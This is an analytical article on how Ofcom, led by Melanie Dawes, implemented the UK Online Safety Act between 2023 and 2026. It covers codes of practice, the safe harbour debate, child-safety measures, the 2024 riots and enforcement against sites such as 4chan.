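# Melanie Dawes on how Ofcom would implement the Online Safety Act

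## The Act and the first plan, October to November 2023

Dame Melanie Dawes is a British economist and former civil servant who became chief executive of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in February 2020. She had spent 15 years at the Treasury, run business tax at the revenue authority and headed the government department for housing and local government. Ofcom then dealt mainly with broadcasting, telecoms and post. Ministers said they were inclined to have it regulate online safety too, and they confirmed this in December 2020.

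The Online Safety Act 2023, the statute behind the new job, took almost three more years. It received Royal Assent, the last step in making a UK law, on 26 October 2023. The Act makes companies legally responsible for managing the risks that their online services pose to people in the UK. It covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and "user-to-user" services, which it defines as those where one user may encounter what another has generated, uploaded or shared. These include social networks, messaging apps, online games, dating sites and file-sharing services. The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they have a significant number of UK users or target the UK market. On the day of Royal Assent, Ofcom (2023) published an implementation plan in which it estimated that more than 100,000 services could fall under the new rules, most of them run by small and medium-sized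 businesses.

The core of the Act is a set of safety duties. A service must first assess, in writing, how illegal content on it could harm its users. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risks to them from legal but harmful material, such as posts that promote self-harm or eating disorders. It must then take proportionate steps to reduce these risks. It must give users a simple way to report content and to complain, including when they think it has wrongly removed their posts, and it must consider free expression and privacy throughout. Parliament also listed over 130 "priority offences", including child sexual abuse, terrorism and fraud, and user-to-user services must act to keep content involving these offences away from their users.

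Ofcom can fine a company that fails in these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum once revenue passes £180 million, while for a small firm the £18 million maximum could exceed its entire revenue. Dawes told MPs on 6 December 2023, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), that a 10% fine would be for the most exceptional circumstances, with persistent refusal to engage and a serious risk to the public. For the worst cases, Ofcom can also ask a court for business disruption measures, which make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers withdraw from a service or block it. Dawes expected to need these mainly against very small companies that ignore the regulator, where a fine may be hard to pursue.

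### How a duty becomes enforceable

Under section 51 of the Online Safety Act 2023, each safety duty starts on the day the first code of practice for that duty comes into force, so companies did not have to meet the safety duties on the day of Royal Assent. A code of practice is Ofcom's list of recommended measures for meeting a duty. Bringing a code into force takes six steps.

1. Ofcom drafts the code and consults on it. The people it must consult include the minister, representatives of companies, users, children and victims, and the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection.
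2. Ofcom weighs the responses and publishes its decisions, with the final code and guidance on risk assessment. It allowed about a year for this with the first codes.
3. Services get three months to carry out their risk assessments.
4. During those months Ofcom submits the code to the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. The minister lays it before Parliament or, on limited grounds such as national security, directs Ofcom to modify it.
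5. The code lies before Parliament for 40 days. Either House can reject it, and Ofcom then has to prepare another draft.
6. If neither House objects, Ofcom issues the code, and it comes into force 21 days later. From then on Ofcom can investigate services and impose penalties.

The 40-day count stops while Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, and while both Houses are away for more than four days. A general election was due, so this was a real risk to the timetable, and Ofcom acknowledged in October 2023 that it had not included the election in its detailed planning. The duties to protect children have an extra stage at the start, in which a service has three months to work out whether children are likely to use it. The period for its children's risk assessment begins only after that.

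Sir Ian Cheshire, who became Ofcom's chair in 2026, later gave a practical reason for this order of events. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026), a session where Dawes also appeared, he argued that without a code Ofcom has nothing to measure a company's response against, and so cannot reach enforcement. His argument is reasonable but incomplete, because Parliament chose to delay the duties until the codes were in place.

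The Act also set a deadline, which Dawes described as tighter than it was. It gives Ofcom 18 months from its passing to submit the first drafts on illegal content and child safety to the Secretary of State, and allows an extension of up to a year. Dawes told the Public Accounts Committee that both sets of protections would be in place after 18 months, at the end of April 2025. Under Ofcom's published plan, the children's duties would become enforceable a few months later, in the summer. Her statement was probably loosely worded rather than a new promise, because in the same answer she described the 18 months as ending with the handover to the Secretary of State. She called 18 months "the bare minimum" for consulting properly.

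### What following a code does in law

Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a company that takes the measures recommended for a duty counts as complying with that duty. This protection, known as the safe harbour, applies even if some harm remains. Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2023), the summary of its first consultation, states that Ofcom will not take enforcement action against such a service for breach of that duty.

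A company may ignore a recommendation and meet the duty in its own way, and under section 50 this does not by itself make it liable to legal proceedings. But it then has to keep extra records, explain how its alternative satisfies the Act, and pay particular regard to free expression and privacy. Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account wherever it is relevant.

Hash matching, for example, compares uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Ofcom proposed it for services with a high risk of child sexual abuse material and for large services with a medium risk. A file-sharing site that adopts the measure as described is treated as complying on that point, though it can use another method if it can show that the method works. Ofcom left private communications and end-to-end encrypted services out of the recommendation, but Dawes told MPs that encrypted services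 would still have to satisfy the regulator that they were doing everything they could. It is less clear how hard Ofcom could press them, because the safe harbour depends only on the measures relevant to a given service.

So a great deal depends on what Ofcom puts in the codes. A company that follows them has little legal reason to go further, and it can skip any protection that Ofcom leaves out without being penalised. This is why the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation and others objected in 2024 that the first drafts fell far short of safety by design, meaning protection built into a product before launch.

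### Three phases and their dates

Ofcom split the work into three phases, and its plan of 26 October 2023 gave forecast dates for each.

| Phase | Subject | Main steps forecast | Duties enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Illegal content | Consultation on 9 November 2023; final codes in autumn 2024 | Around the end of 2024 |
| Two | Children, pornography, and the protection of women and girls | Draft guidance for pornography sites in December 2023; consultation on child safety in spring 2024; final children's codes in spring 2025 | Summer 2025 |
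| Three | Extra duties for categorised services | Advice to the minister in spring 2024; register of services by the end of 2024; final codes around the end of 2025 | Early 2026 |

Categorised services, mostly the largest, are those above thresholds that the government sets. Their extra duties include publishing transparency reports, giving users more control over what they see, and dealing with fraudulent advertising. Ofcom expected that this phase would not affect most of the 100,000 services. Ofcom had least control over this phase because it could not create the register until the minister had put the thresholds into secondary legislation.

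Dawes explained the order to the Public Accounts Committee. Many of the illegal harms were already crimes in UK law, and that part of the Bill had settled early, so Ofcom had been able to prepare. Ofcom was less prepared for the areas that Parliament was still arguing over late in the Bill's passage. The number of regulatory documents had by then grown to more than 50, and about ten were already out in draft. Dawes told the MPs that "the road map is published, and we expect to stick to it."

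The plan's dates slipped by different amounts. The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the children's codes on 25 July 2025, according to another firm, Mishcon de Reya. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), puts full implementation at mid-2027.

Before the duties began, Ofcom had already set up supervision, a practice taken from financial regulation in which a dedicated team stays in continuing contact with a company. Dawes said it supervised around 40 companies, including some small and risky ones. Ofcom could not yet fine any of them for breaching the new duties. When a member suggested that the message was to act now or face punishment later, Dawes agreed.

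### Judging systems, not posts

In November 2021, before the Act existed, Dawes explained in Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom chief time for strong external oversight of social media* (2021) that the regulator would not moderate individual pieces of content. She repeated this on the day of Royal Assent, in a statement in Ofcom's *Creating a safer life online for people in the UK* (2023), and again two weeks later when the first consultation opened. In *Online safety regulation is here, Ofcom is ready*, an article for the Daily Telegraph of 9 November, Dawes (2023) wrote: "Importantly, Ofcom is not a censor. We won't have powers to take content down." She described Ofcom's job as tackling the root causes of harm by setting standards and making firms design their services with safety in mind.

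Ofcom's plan stated the same principle in more legal terms. The regulator would look at a company's systems and processes: how it assesses risk, who is accountable for safety, how it staffs and trains its moderators, and what its product does by default. It would not investigate individual complaints or tell firms to remove particular posts or accounts.

Illegal content on a site does not by itself prove a breach, because the duty is to run proportionate systems, and such systems will sometimes miss things. Dawes told MPs that Facebook alone would have moderated hundreds of thousands of pieces of content since the hearing began. No set of processes would be foolproof at that scale. Suppose the same illegal image appears on two file-sharing sites. One has assessed its risks, uses hash matching and removes the image soon after learning of it. The other has no risk assessment and nobody reading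 the reports it receives. Ofcom has a case against the second site, and would have one even on a day when the site hosted nothing illegal.

Dawes's claim that Ofcom is "not a censor" is accurate about Ofcom's own powers, but companies facing a large fine may still remove too much. The draft code asked every user-to-user service to have systems for swiftly taking down illegal content it knows about. Companies therefore do remove posts under the law, and they decide which ones. Civil liberties groups such as Big Brother Watch worried about this indirect pressure to remove posts. Ofcom acknowledged part of this problem, noting that automated tools can remove legitimate material by mistake, and it proposed that larger and riskier services set targets for the accuracy of moderation as well as its speed.

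The principle also has a drawback for the public. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, the committee's deputy chair, pointed out that viewers can complain to Ofcom about a television programme and have the complaint acted on, but parents who find something dreadful online cannot. He expected people to be disappointed. Dawes did not really dispute this, but said that the volume made any other approach impossible, that complaints would still help Ofcom spot patterns, and that the regulator needed help explaining what the Act does and does not do.

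### Grooming as a worked example

In the Telegraph, Dawes used the example of grooming, in which an adult builds contact with a child in order to abuse them, and it shows the difference between the two approaches well. Ofcom said in its consultation summary that perpetrators commonly send friend requests to large numbers of children, approach the friends of any child who accepts, and message children they have no connection with.

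If one of those children receives an abusive message and reports it, a moderator removes it and perhaps closes the sender's account. This is worth doing, and Ofcom's draft also covered easy reporting and properly resourced moderation. But the child has read the message before the moderator removes it. The other children who got the same friend request are no safer, and the adult can try again from a new account.

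Ofcom's proposed defaults would interrupt the approach earlier, without anyone at Ofcom having to read or judge messages. According to Ofcom's *Tech firms must clamp down on illegal online materials* (2023), children would not see lists of suggested friends or appear in anyone else's, so the platform would stop introducing them to strangers. Other users could not see a child's list of connections, so one accepted request would no longer expose a whole circle of friends. Accounts outside that list could not send the child direct messages, and nobody could see the child's location. On a service without friend connections, the child would have to confirm before seeing a stranger's message.

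The settings would apply to every user-to-user service with a high risk of grooming, whatever its size, and to large services with a medium risk. A large service was one with more than 7 million monthly UK users, roughly a tenth of the population. Ofcom estimated the one-off cost at tens of thousands of pounds for a small service and hundreds of thousands for a large one, and considered this proportionate given the severity of the crime.

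The defaults had two weaknesses. A child could switch them off, although the service would have to explain what protection the child was giving up. More seriously, they would work only if the service knew which users were children. For the time being Ofcom would let companies rely on the age users typed in, even though it said its own research showed this was inadequate because children often give a false one. The main design measure in the first phase therefore depended on proposals for better age checks, which were not due until the following year, as part of phase two.

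To argue for urgency, Dawes cited a December 2022 survey of 2,031 children aged 11 to 18. About 60% had experienced online contact that potentially made them uncomfortable, 30% had received an unwanted friend or follow request, and around one in six had either received naked or half-dressed photos or been asked to share their own. The 60% figure measures potentially unwelcome contact, not grooming. The figure for photos is more alarming. Dawes wrote that if such approaches were as common outdoors, many parents would hardly want their children to leave the house.

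In the same article, she warned that the job "won't be quick or easy to achieve" and that Ofcom could not do it alone. The technical detail had to be right, and the draft regulations already ran to 1,000 pages. She also wrote that "we cannot solve the internet's every ill". She saw peril as part of human life and thought adults should not try to shield young people from all of it, but should refuse to accept risks online that they would never accept elsewhere. A month later, she told MPs that very small websites in the United States, some of which do not even make clear where their headquarters are, would not be easy to tackle. Ofcom would have to decide which problems to follow up and which it could do nothing about.

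## Consultation, criticism and the first codes, 2024

A year after the Act passed, no company yet had to meet any of its safety duties. On 17 October 2024 Dawes wrote to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and of a cross-party group on digital regulation about Ofcom's progress. She said that Ofcom had consulted on illegal content, pornography and child safety, and was on track to publish the codes for illegal content and for children by 26 April 2025. She also explained why Ofcom was doing the work in this order.

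### Known solutions first

Dawes wrote that Ofcom was "moving fastest where there are known solutions". Her examples were hash matching to find child sexual abuse images, and age checks that separate adults from under-18s. She expected both to have a large effect once many services used them. The Act was so broad that Ofcom could not give every part of it equal weight in the first year.

Ofcom had a good legal reason to hurry, which it set out in *Our approach to developing Codes measures*, published with the final codes that December. Users had no enforceable protection until the codes came into force, and a longer search for better measures would have prolonged the wait. Some companies acted before they had to. In a news release on the day of Dawes's letter, *Countdown to a safer life online* (2024), Ofcom said that Meta and Snapchat had made changes it had proposed to stop strangers contacting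 children. But Dawes later told peers that the social media companies were responding partly to the European Union.

Proven tools deal only with problems that already have a solution. Hash matching, for example, cannot detect images that nobody has yet identified. Dawes wrote that "speed and comprehensiveness are difficult to achieve together". She described the first codes as a foundation on which Ofcom would build, starting with a consultation on further measures in spring 2025. She also acknowledged that smaller organisations had struggled to get through the mass of evidence Ofcom had published.

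### Why the extra duties moved back

In October 2023, Ofcom planned to finish the codes on the duties of categorised services around the end of 2025. Dawes now expected only to open the consultation on them by early 2026.

Part of the delay was outside Ofcom's control. It had sent ministers its advice on the thresholds on 29 February 2024, but the government had still not put them into law. They came into force on 27 February 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025).

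Of the remaining work, Dawes wanted transparency reports to come first. She thought they would be among Ofcom's most effective tools because they would give the public its first hard evidence of how well companies' safety measures worked. Ofcom would send draft notices a few weeks after publishing the register in summer 2025, and she expected the first reports around the end of that year.

For the remaining duties, such as preventing fraudulent advertising and applying terms of service consistently, Dawes wanted to collect evidence through formal information requests, which companies must answer. Ofcom had not used these for the earlier codes because the timetable was too short. She wrote that this limited those codes to what Ofcom could find in research or published data, and that skipping the requests again would be "a false economy". Her admission, two months before the first codes came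 out, gave some support to the critics who thought the drafts too thin.

Dawes wrote that these decisions added about six months. A progress report published the same day, Ofcom's *Implementing the Online Safety Act* (2024), put the consultation about a year behind the original plan. The two figures are compatible because the longer one also includes delays from the missing thresholds and from Ofcom moving staff to other work, including guidance on protecting women and girls. But a parliamentarian who read only the letter would have seen only the six-month figure.

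### Small but risky services

A month earlier, Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, had asked how Ofcom would deal with small forums that tell people how to die by suicide or that exist purely to stir up hatred. In his letter of 10 September 2024, *'Small but risky' online services under the Online Safety Act*, he pointed out that many of these services are not run with their users' interests in mind.

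Dawes replied the next day. She wrote that the draft codes already set stricter requirements for risky services, even small ones, and gave the grooming settings and hash matching as examples. Ofcom had also set up a supervision taskforce for small, risky services, which would focus on child sexual abuse material, terrorism, hate, and offences against women and girls. A separate team looked for new problems on services that Ofcom did not supervise. If a service refused to engage and Ofcom had evidence that it was breaking the rules, Ofcom would quickly take enforcement action. Dawes thought that for some services, business disruption measures might be "the best or only way" to protect people.

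Dawes cited Ofcom's experience with earlier, narrower rules for UK-based video-sharing platforms, under which every adult platform covered had introduced age verification. That record is encouraging, but Ofcom can enforce rules much more easily against a UK-based company than against an anonymous forum abroad.

Her examples from the codes also did not quite match Kyle's question. Grooming settings and hash matching protect children from sexual abuse, but he had asked about suicide forums and hate sites. For those sites, the drafts relied mainly on general measures such as moderation and complaints, and an operator who welcomes the content is unlikely to moderate it in good faith. Dawes more or less accepted this when she wrote that enforcement might work best against services that knowingly attract such users. The protection she offered against the sites that worried Kyle most therefore depended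 on powers Ofcom could not use until the following spring.

### Removal or design

The most detailed criticism of the drafts had come in February 2024, in the Online Safety Act Network's *Full response to Ofcom's consultation on protecting people from illegal harms online*. The network brings together more than 60 civil society organisations, campaigners and advocates. The response starts from section 1 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, under which the duties on companies "seek to secure" services that are "safe by design". The government added this section late, in the House of Lords. The minister, Lord Parkinson, told peers there that providers must design their functions to limit the risk of harm.

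The network praised the evidence Ofcom had gathered on how particular features contribute to crime and abuse, but found that little of it had reached the draft codes. Most of the measures dealt with illegal content after it had appeared, and usually after somebody had seen it, through user reports, removal by moderators and complaints handling.

Product testing was one of the Online Safety Act Network's main examples. Ofcom suggested that companies use test results in their risk assessments, but generally expected this only of larger services. The network pointed out in its *Illegal Harms Consultation Response*, a table of supporting evidence, that food and electrical safety standards apply to firms of every size. 5Rights made a similar case about missing features. Its briefing *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), which the NSPCC, the Molly Rose Foundation and others also backed,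 listed livestreaming, posts that disappear after a set time, and recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees next.

Ofcom replied that several of its measures did concern design. It named the grooming defaults, tools for users to control their experience, and a requirement for some services to collect safety data when they test changes to their recommender systems. The grooming defaults show that the network's table exaggerated in describing Ofcom's measures as limited to takedown. 5Rights made the more defensible claim that most of the measures were not built to prevent harm in the first place.

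The network also reminded Ofcom of an assurance Dawes had given peers in April 2023, as the Lords began to examine the Bill in detail. She had written that Ofcom was "well-advanced in gathering the necessary evidence" on illegal harms, including on the systems companies could use against them. The network did not think the drafts bore this out. It quoted an Ofcom official who told a webinar in January 2024 that voluntary principles would go further than the codes "for quite a while", because a code needs stronger evidence. Dawes's own remark eight months later about the limits of published data suggests that the network was right.

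### The safe harbour objection

Critics found the thin first codes harder to accept because, they argue, the safe harbour means companies do not have to deal with whatever the codes left out.

1. Section 49 of the Act protects a service that adopts the recommended measures.
2. Ofcom recommends a measure only if it has enough evidence that the measure is proportionate, so the codes do not cover every risk.
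3. A service may find one of the uncovered risks in its own risk assessment, and no measure in the code obliges it to reduce that risk.
4. The service can therefore leave a known risk untouched, and Ofcom cannot penalise it for breach of the duty.

A company that runs a video app, for example, might discover that offenders use its livestreams to approach children. The first codes contained general measures on moderation and children's settings, but Ofcom was still considering the evidence for measures specific to livestreaming. The company could adopt every measure that applied to it without changing how its livestreams worked.

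Some critics went further and predicted that companies would drop existing protections that exceeded the code. The network quoted a warning from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that compliance could become "a ceiling for harm reduction, rather than a floor". This prediction is harder to establish than the legal argument, because companies have other reasons to keep protections, including pressure from advertisers and the laws of other countries. But Airbnb raised a related concern, telling Ofcom that detailed rules might lead firms to adopt the recommended measure instead of investing in a better one of their own.

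The network proposed a catch-all measure to close the gap. Every service would test new features during development, respond to the risks in its risk assessment, if necessary by redesigning or withdrawing a feature, and measure whether the response had worked. Ofcom refused because it could recommend only measures whose impact it had assessed, and it could not assess a measure without knowing what compliance would involve. It also thought a general instruction to deal with risks would be too vague for a company to know whether it had done enough to be protected. It did amend the final codes so that companies would have formal processes for reporting and auditing the remaining risks, but the amendment does not require them to reduce those risks.

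Lord Knight of Weymouth put the objection to Dawes on 14 October 2025, at the hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Ofcom leadership* (2025). "We have taken that approach because it is set out in the Act," she replied. She said Parliament had chosen the safe harbour and had also required the measures to be clear and detailed. Where the codes missed an evident risk, she said, "it is on us to try to come up with new measures". She added that sometimes there would be none, as in private messaging, where Parliament had limited what Ofcom could require.

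She is plainly right about the safe harbour. Ofcom cannot remove a protection that Parliament wrote into the Act, and 5Rights and its allies accept that it exists. The two sides disagree about how specific the measures have to be. The Act says that measures must be "sufficiently clear, and at a sufficiently detailed level" for providers to understand what they entail in practice. The network takes this to mean that a company must understand its obligation, and argues that the company can still choose how to meet it.

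The Act's wording supports Dawes more than the network acknowledges. The network paraphrases it as "clear and precise", which omits the word "detailed". An instruction to respond to whatever risks turn up is hardly detailed, but a requirement to test each new feature before launch, record the results and measure the effect of any fix could well be detailed enough. Ofcom's codes already include flexible measures like this, such as setting performance targets for moderation and tracking new kinds of illegal harm. The Act therefore explains why the safe harbour exists and probably rules out the loosest form of catch-all, but it does not account for all the gaps.

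Dawes's reply also concedes much of the objection. If Ofcom has to develop a new measure whenever it finds a risk that existing measures don't cover, then such risks exist, and companies remain protected while the new measure goes through consultation and Parliament. She told the committee that Ofcom had sent inadequate risk assessments back to some of the biggest companies. Sending an assessment back may reveal a hidden risk, but it does not oblige the company to reduce it.

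Later in the same hearing she said that Ofcom's approach focused on outcomes, and that the real test was what Instagram shows a 13-year-old girl after she has liked a few posts. That is a sensible way to check whether a company has put a measure into effect. But the safe harbour protects a company that has done so, even if the outcome is bad.

### The August 2024 riots

Riots spread across the UK in the summer of 2024 after the murders in Southport, in north-west England. In October, Kyle asked Ofcom in *Tackling illegal content online and implementation of the Online Safety Act* for its assessment of how illegal content and disinformation had spread. Dawes replied on 22 October that false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker had appeared almost at once, some from accounts with more than 100,000 followers. High-profile accounts had reached millions of people with posts about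 the events, and some platforms had dealt with tens of thousands of illegal or harmful posts. An analyst told Ofcom that calls for a demonstration at a local mosque were circulating in private groups within two hours of the vigil for the victims. Some closed groups, a few with thousands of members, had identified targets for arson.

Dawes saw a "clear connection" between this activity and the violence. She relied partly on confidential information from the companies and named none of them, so outsiders could not check which had responded badly. She made no finding on whether any company would have broken the law, because the duties were not yet in force.

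She then said that the draft codes would have required platforms to have terms of service that protected users from illegal content, enough trained moderators to cope with a surge, and reporting tools that worked under pressure. Some platforms would also have had to check whether changes to their recommender systems exposed users to more illegal material. She was therefore confident that the codes would have given Ofcom "a firm basis for urgent engagement" with the companies. The claim was modest, because Ofcom's staff had already spoken to many of the largest platforms that August. The Act would have added the power to investigate and penalise them afterwards.

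A year later, at the October 2025 hearing, Dawes was more cautious still. Lord Holmes of Richmond told her that, according to other witnesses, Ofcom's proposed crisis measures would have made no difference after Southport. Dawes disagreed, but said Ofcom did not believe the Act "would have mitigated all the concerns". The Act does not name misinformation or disinformation as harms. Its duties covered a false post about the attacker's identity only if the post was also illegal, for instance because the sender knew it was false and meant to cause harm, but many of the people who passed the rumour on presumably believed it.

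She had more faith in emergency protocols, under which a company sets up a team and watches for incitement as soon as a crisis begins. She told the committee that platforms with protocols had managed the risk of illegal activity better during the riots. In her 2024 letter, she had promised to propose a measure on them, but it was too late for the first codes.

### The codes of December 2024

Ofcom published those codes on 16 December 2024, four months before the deadline. According to Ofcom's *Time for tech firms to act* (2024), they contained more than 40 measures and drew on over 200 consultation responses. Most of the measures were broadly as Ofcom had proposed in November 2023. The main extension was that hash matching now also applied to smaller file-hosting and file-storage services. Ofcom also gave companies more guidance on recognising intimate image abuse and posts by criminals who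 coerce women into prostitution. It dropped some measures for small, low-risk services.

Dawes wrote to parliamentarians the same day (*Online Safety Act*, 2024) that companies had until 16 March 2025 to complete their risk assessments and that the safety measures would apply from 17 March. Early enforcement would concentrate on risk assessments and on serious harms such as child sexual abuse material, fraud and children's access to pornography. For the spring consultation, she wrote, Ofcom was considering crisis protocols, artificial intelligence to detect illegal content, blocking the accounts of people who share child abuse images, and hash matching for terrorist content and intimate images. Ofcom's decision on detecting intimate images came only in May 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

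Critics remained dissatisfied. The charity 5Rights complained in *Holes not fixed* that Ofcom had weakened the drafts in places, above all by asking companies to take down illegal content only where this was "technically feasible". In the BBC News article *Social media given 'last chance' to tackle illegal posts*, the NSPCC said the new rules could at worst create a loophole for abuse in private messages. Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, was "astonished and disappointed" to find so few specific measures on suicide and self-harm.

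Dawes told the BBC that this was the industry's "last chance" to make changes. If companies did not seriously change how they ran their services, she expected demands for "things like bans for children on social media" to grow more vigorous. Such a ban would be a matter for the government and Parliament, but she could promise enforcement from March.

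## The first duties in force and the first enforcement, 2025

From 17 March 2025 Ofcom could investigate and fine services that failed to meet their duties on illegal content. The duties to protect children took effect on 25 July. Services that allowed pornography, or posts promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, had to use highly effective age assurance, meaning age checks accurate and robust enough that children could not normally get past them. They also had to keep this material out of children's feeds and show children much less violent or hateful content.

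Dawes defended the rules in a 2025 interview with the radio station LBC, covered in The Independent's *‘Very ambitious’ online safety rules will protect under-18s, Ofcom boss says*. She said illegal material "must just not be allowed on platforms" and that companies must quickly take down anything that gets through. That is stricter than the actual duty, which is to run proportionate systems. She also wanted parents involved when a child opens an account at 13, but did not accept parental controls as an excuse for platforms to neglect their own responsibilities.

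At the start of the year Ofcom wrote to companies about five areas where it expected improvement. Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, discussed two of them when he appeared with Dawes before the Communications and Digital Committee on 14 October 2025. Ofcom made much faster progress on the first, age checks on pornography sites, than on the second, what teenagers see in their feeds. Bunting said the age checks were fairly easy to judge, because anyone can see whether a site has them. He said feeds were much harder to judge, because age checks, moderation and recommender systems all affect what teenagers see.

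### From supervision to the courts

Dawes described Ofcom's tools to MPs on 20 May 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of Ofcom* (2025). The first was supervision, in which between 60 and 70 staff dealt with about 50 companies, some household names and others small and risky. By the end of March, Ofcom had received nearly all the illegal content risk assessments it had asked for. Supervisors would challenge the weak ones, then press for better measures and decide when to escalate. A separate team sifted tips from journalists, charities and other sources.

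Ofcom can also send formal information requests. Dawes told peers in October that Ofcom used these when it needed systematic information, but not when a company had already disclosed the facts. If supervision fails, Ofcom can open an investigation, which may end in a fine. The last resort is a court order for business disruption measures, and in May Ofcom was still working out how to apply for one. Dawes does not take part in enforcement decisions.

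Dawes said that Ofcom went "straight to enforcement" against some small sites because they did not engage with it at all and the risk to the public was high.

She also told the MPs that a company could not leave a risk unmitigated just because the codes had no measure for it, and that supervisors would ask what it planned to do. Supervisors can ask, but because of the safe harbour, she promised more than Ofcom could enforce.

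Supervision is also hard for outsiders to judge. Dawes refused to publish the names of the companies Ofcom met, arguing that naming them would have a chilling effect on the discussions. After the attack on a Manchester synagogue on 2 October 2025, supervisors contacted all the big platforms the same day, but she would not tell peers how any particular company had responded. Hersey (2026) reported in *UK's Ofcom wants to go public on progress with supervised big companies* that by January 2026 she was giving "deep thought" to saying more in public.

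### The first cases

Ofcom began enforcement with its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), which opened on 16 January and covered age checks across the industry, starting with sites that publish their own material. In April Ofcom opened an investigation into a suicide forum, which it does not name, to avoid publicising it. In May it began investigating two pornography sites and a "nudify" app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes.

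Nine more investigations followed in June, during London Tech Week, including one into the anonymous message board 4chan. Dawes told an audience there, "I do think the UK is leading in this area", according to uktech.news' *LTW 25*. It was early to say so, because the children's duties were still more than a month away. She also contrasted Ofcom, which she called independent and "not political", with the European Union's arrangements.

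On 13 October Ofcom announced the first results. Some small file-sharing services had started hash matching, which Dawes attributed to enforcement. This was a solid gain because hash matching runs automatically on every upload.

Other companies chose to block UK visitors. Dawes called this "another significant protection", and in May she had said that it might be an entirely appropriate response from a small, risky platform. But she did not accept every block. Ofcom took enforcement action against one company that had announced on its front page that it had blocked UK visitors and that they could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

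A site can end an Ofcom case by blocking UK users. Ofcom suspended its inquiry into Kiwi Farms, an American forum, after the site did this, according to Mondaq's *dear ofcom your case is legally void*. In July 2026, Bennett (2026) reported in *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock* that Ofcom could take no further legal action against the suicide forum because the forum had blocked most UK users, although people could still reach it through a VPN. Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's group director for online safety, explained in a letter to the Lords committee on 6 October 2026 that the Act lets Ofcom start the court process only while a breach continues. An operator can therefore stop the process by blocking UK users, and could easily lift the block later.

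### 4chan

On 13 October 2025, Ofcom also announced a £20,000 fine on 4chan for ignoring its information requests. The site's lawyer reportedly said it would pay "when pigs fly". 4chan and Kiwi Farms had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington.

Ofcom argued that it was immune from the suit as part of a foreign state, and that the dispute belonged in the UK, where 4chan had 1.4 million monthly users and promoted that figure to advertisers. The forums replied that an exception for commercial activity removed any immunity. Judge Rudolph Contreras sided with Ofcom and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

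Ofcom's win did not help it collect any money. It had fined 4chan another £520,000 in 2026 over the site's age checks, illegal content risk assessment and terms of service. When Ofcom renewed its demand for payment, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. The judge had also pointed out that 4chan claims to have no presence outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment there. American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties.

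Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats the judge's remarks as settling the matter. He quotes Dawes telling MPs on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne is right that the fines look close to uncollectable. But the judge's remarks were not part of his ruling, and he did not decide whether the constitutional claims were correct. Dawes had already told MPs in May 2025 that enforcement against small overseas companies would be difficult, and that Ofcom would sometimes have to choose between pursuing a case in a foreign court and dealing with a more serious risk elsewhere. If 4chan remains in breach, Ofcom can also ask a UK court to have the site blocked, a possibility Byrne says his client has already accepted.

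### Who has paid

By 18 December 2025 Ofcom had fined three services, including a pornography company fined £1 million, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025). In March 2026 another minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, reported eight fines on five providers and investigations into 94 sites. One fine had been paid, one was under appeal, and the others were not yet due.

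The total then grew quickly, mostly because of pornography. Figueiredo (2026), in *Porn platforms’ UK age-check fines spotlight questions over Ofcom’s transparency*, reported a record £1.35 million fine in February and complained that there was little public information about who had paid. In July Ofcom fined the operator of Fapello.com £630,000 (McGrady, 2026, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*). In September it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request (Ofcom, 2026).

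According to Griffiths's letter, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in all. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount. Most of the early targets were overseas companies with no UK assets for bailiffs to seize, and some had registered in places that reveal little about their owners. Ofcom cannot ask for business disruption measures solely because a fine is unpaid. Griffiths expected larger companies to be more likely to pay, and they usually have UK assets that Ofcom could pursue.

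The proportion of fines paid is a poor measure of whether sites have changed. For example, the provider Ofcom fined in September introduced age checks. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, Tsai (2026) quotes a report that Dawes told MPs on 20 October 2026 that nine of the 11 had not paid, four sites had geo-blocked the UK and three were running unchanged. Those three are the clearest failures, because Ofcom has obtained neither the money nor any protection for users.

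### Why pornography sites complied

Dawes told peers in October 2025 that more of the pornography industry had introduced age checks that summer than most people, including Ofcom, had expected. X, Discord, Reddit and Bluesky had introduced checks too. She said this was because Ofcom was enforcing the rule and had been "clear about the outcome" without prescribing the method. At London Tech Week she had described telling companies that there were "four, five or six ways" to check age and that they should choose one and discuss it with Ofcom.

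Her explanation is plausible, because a site can choose whichever method costs it least or loses it the fewest customers. But pornography was an unusually easy case, since the rule is simple and Ofcom can check compliance by visiting the site, so it is hard to tell how much the free choice of method contributed. Her explanation is also somewhat at odds with her defence of detailed codes at the same hearing, because critics of the safe harbour had asked for something similar to the age-check approach.

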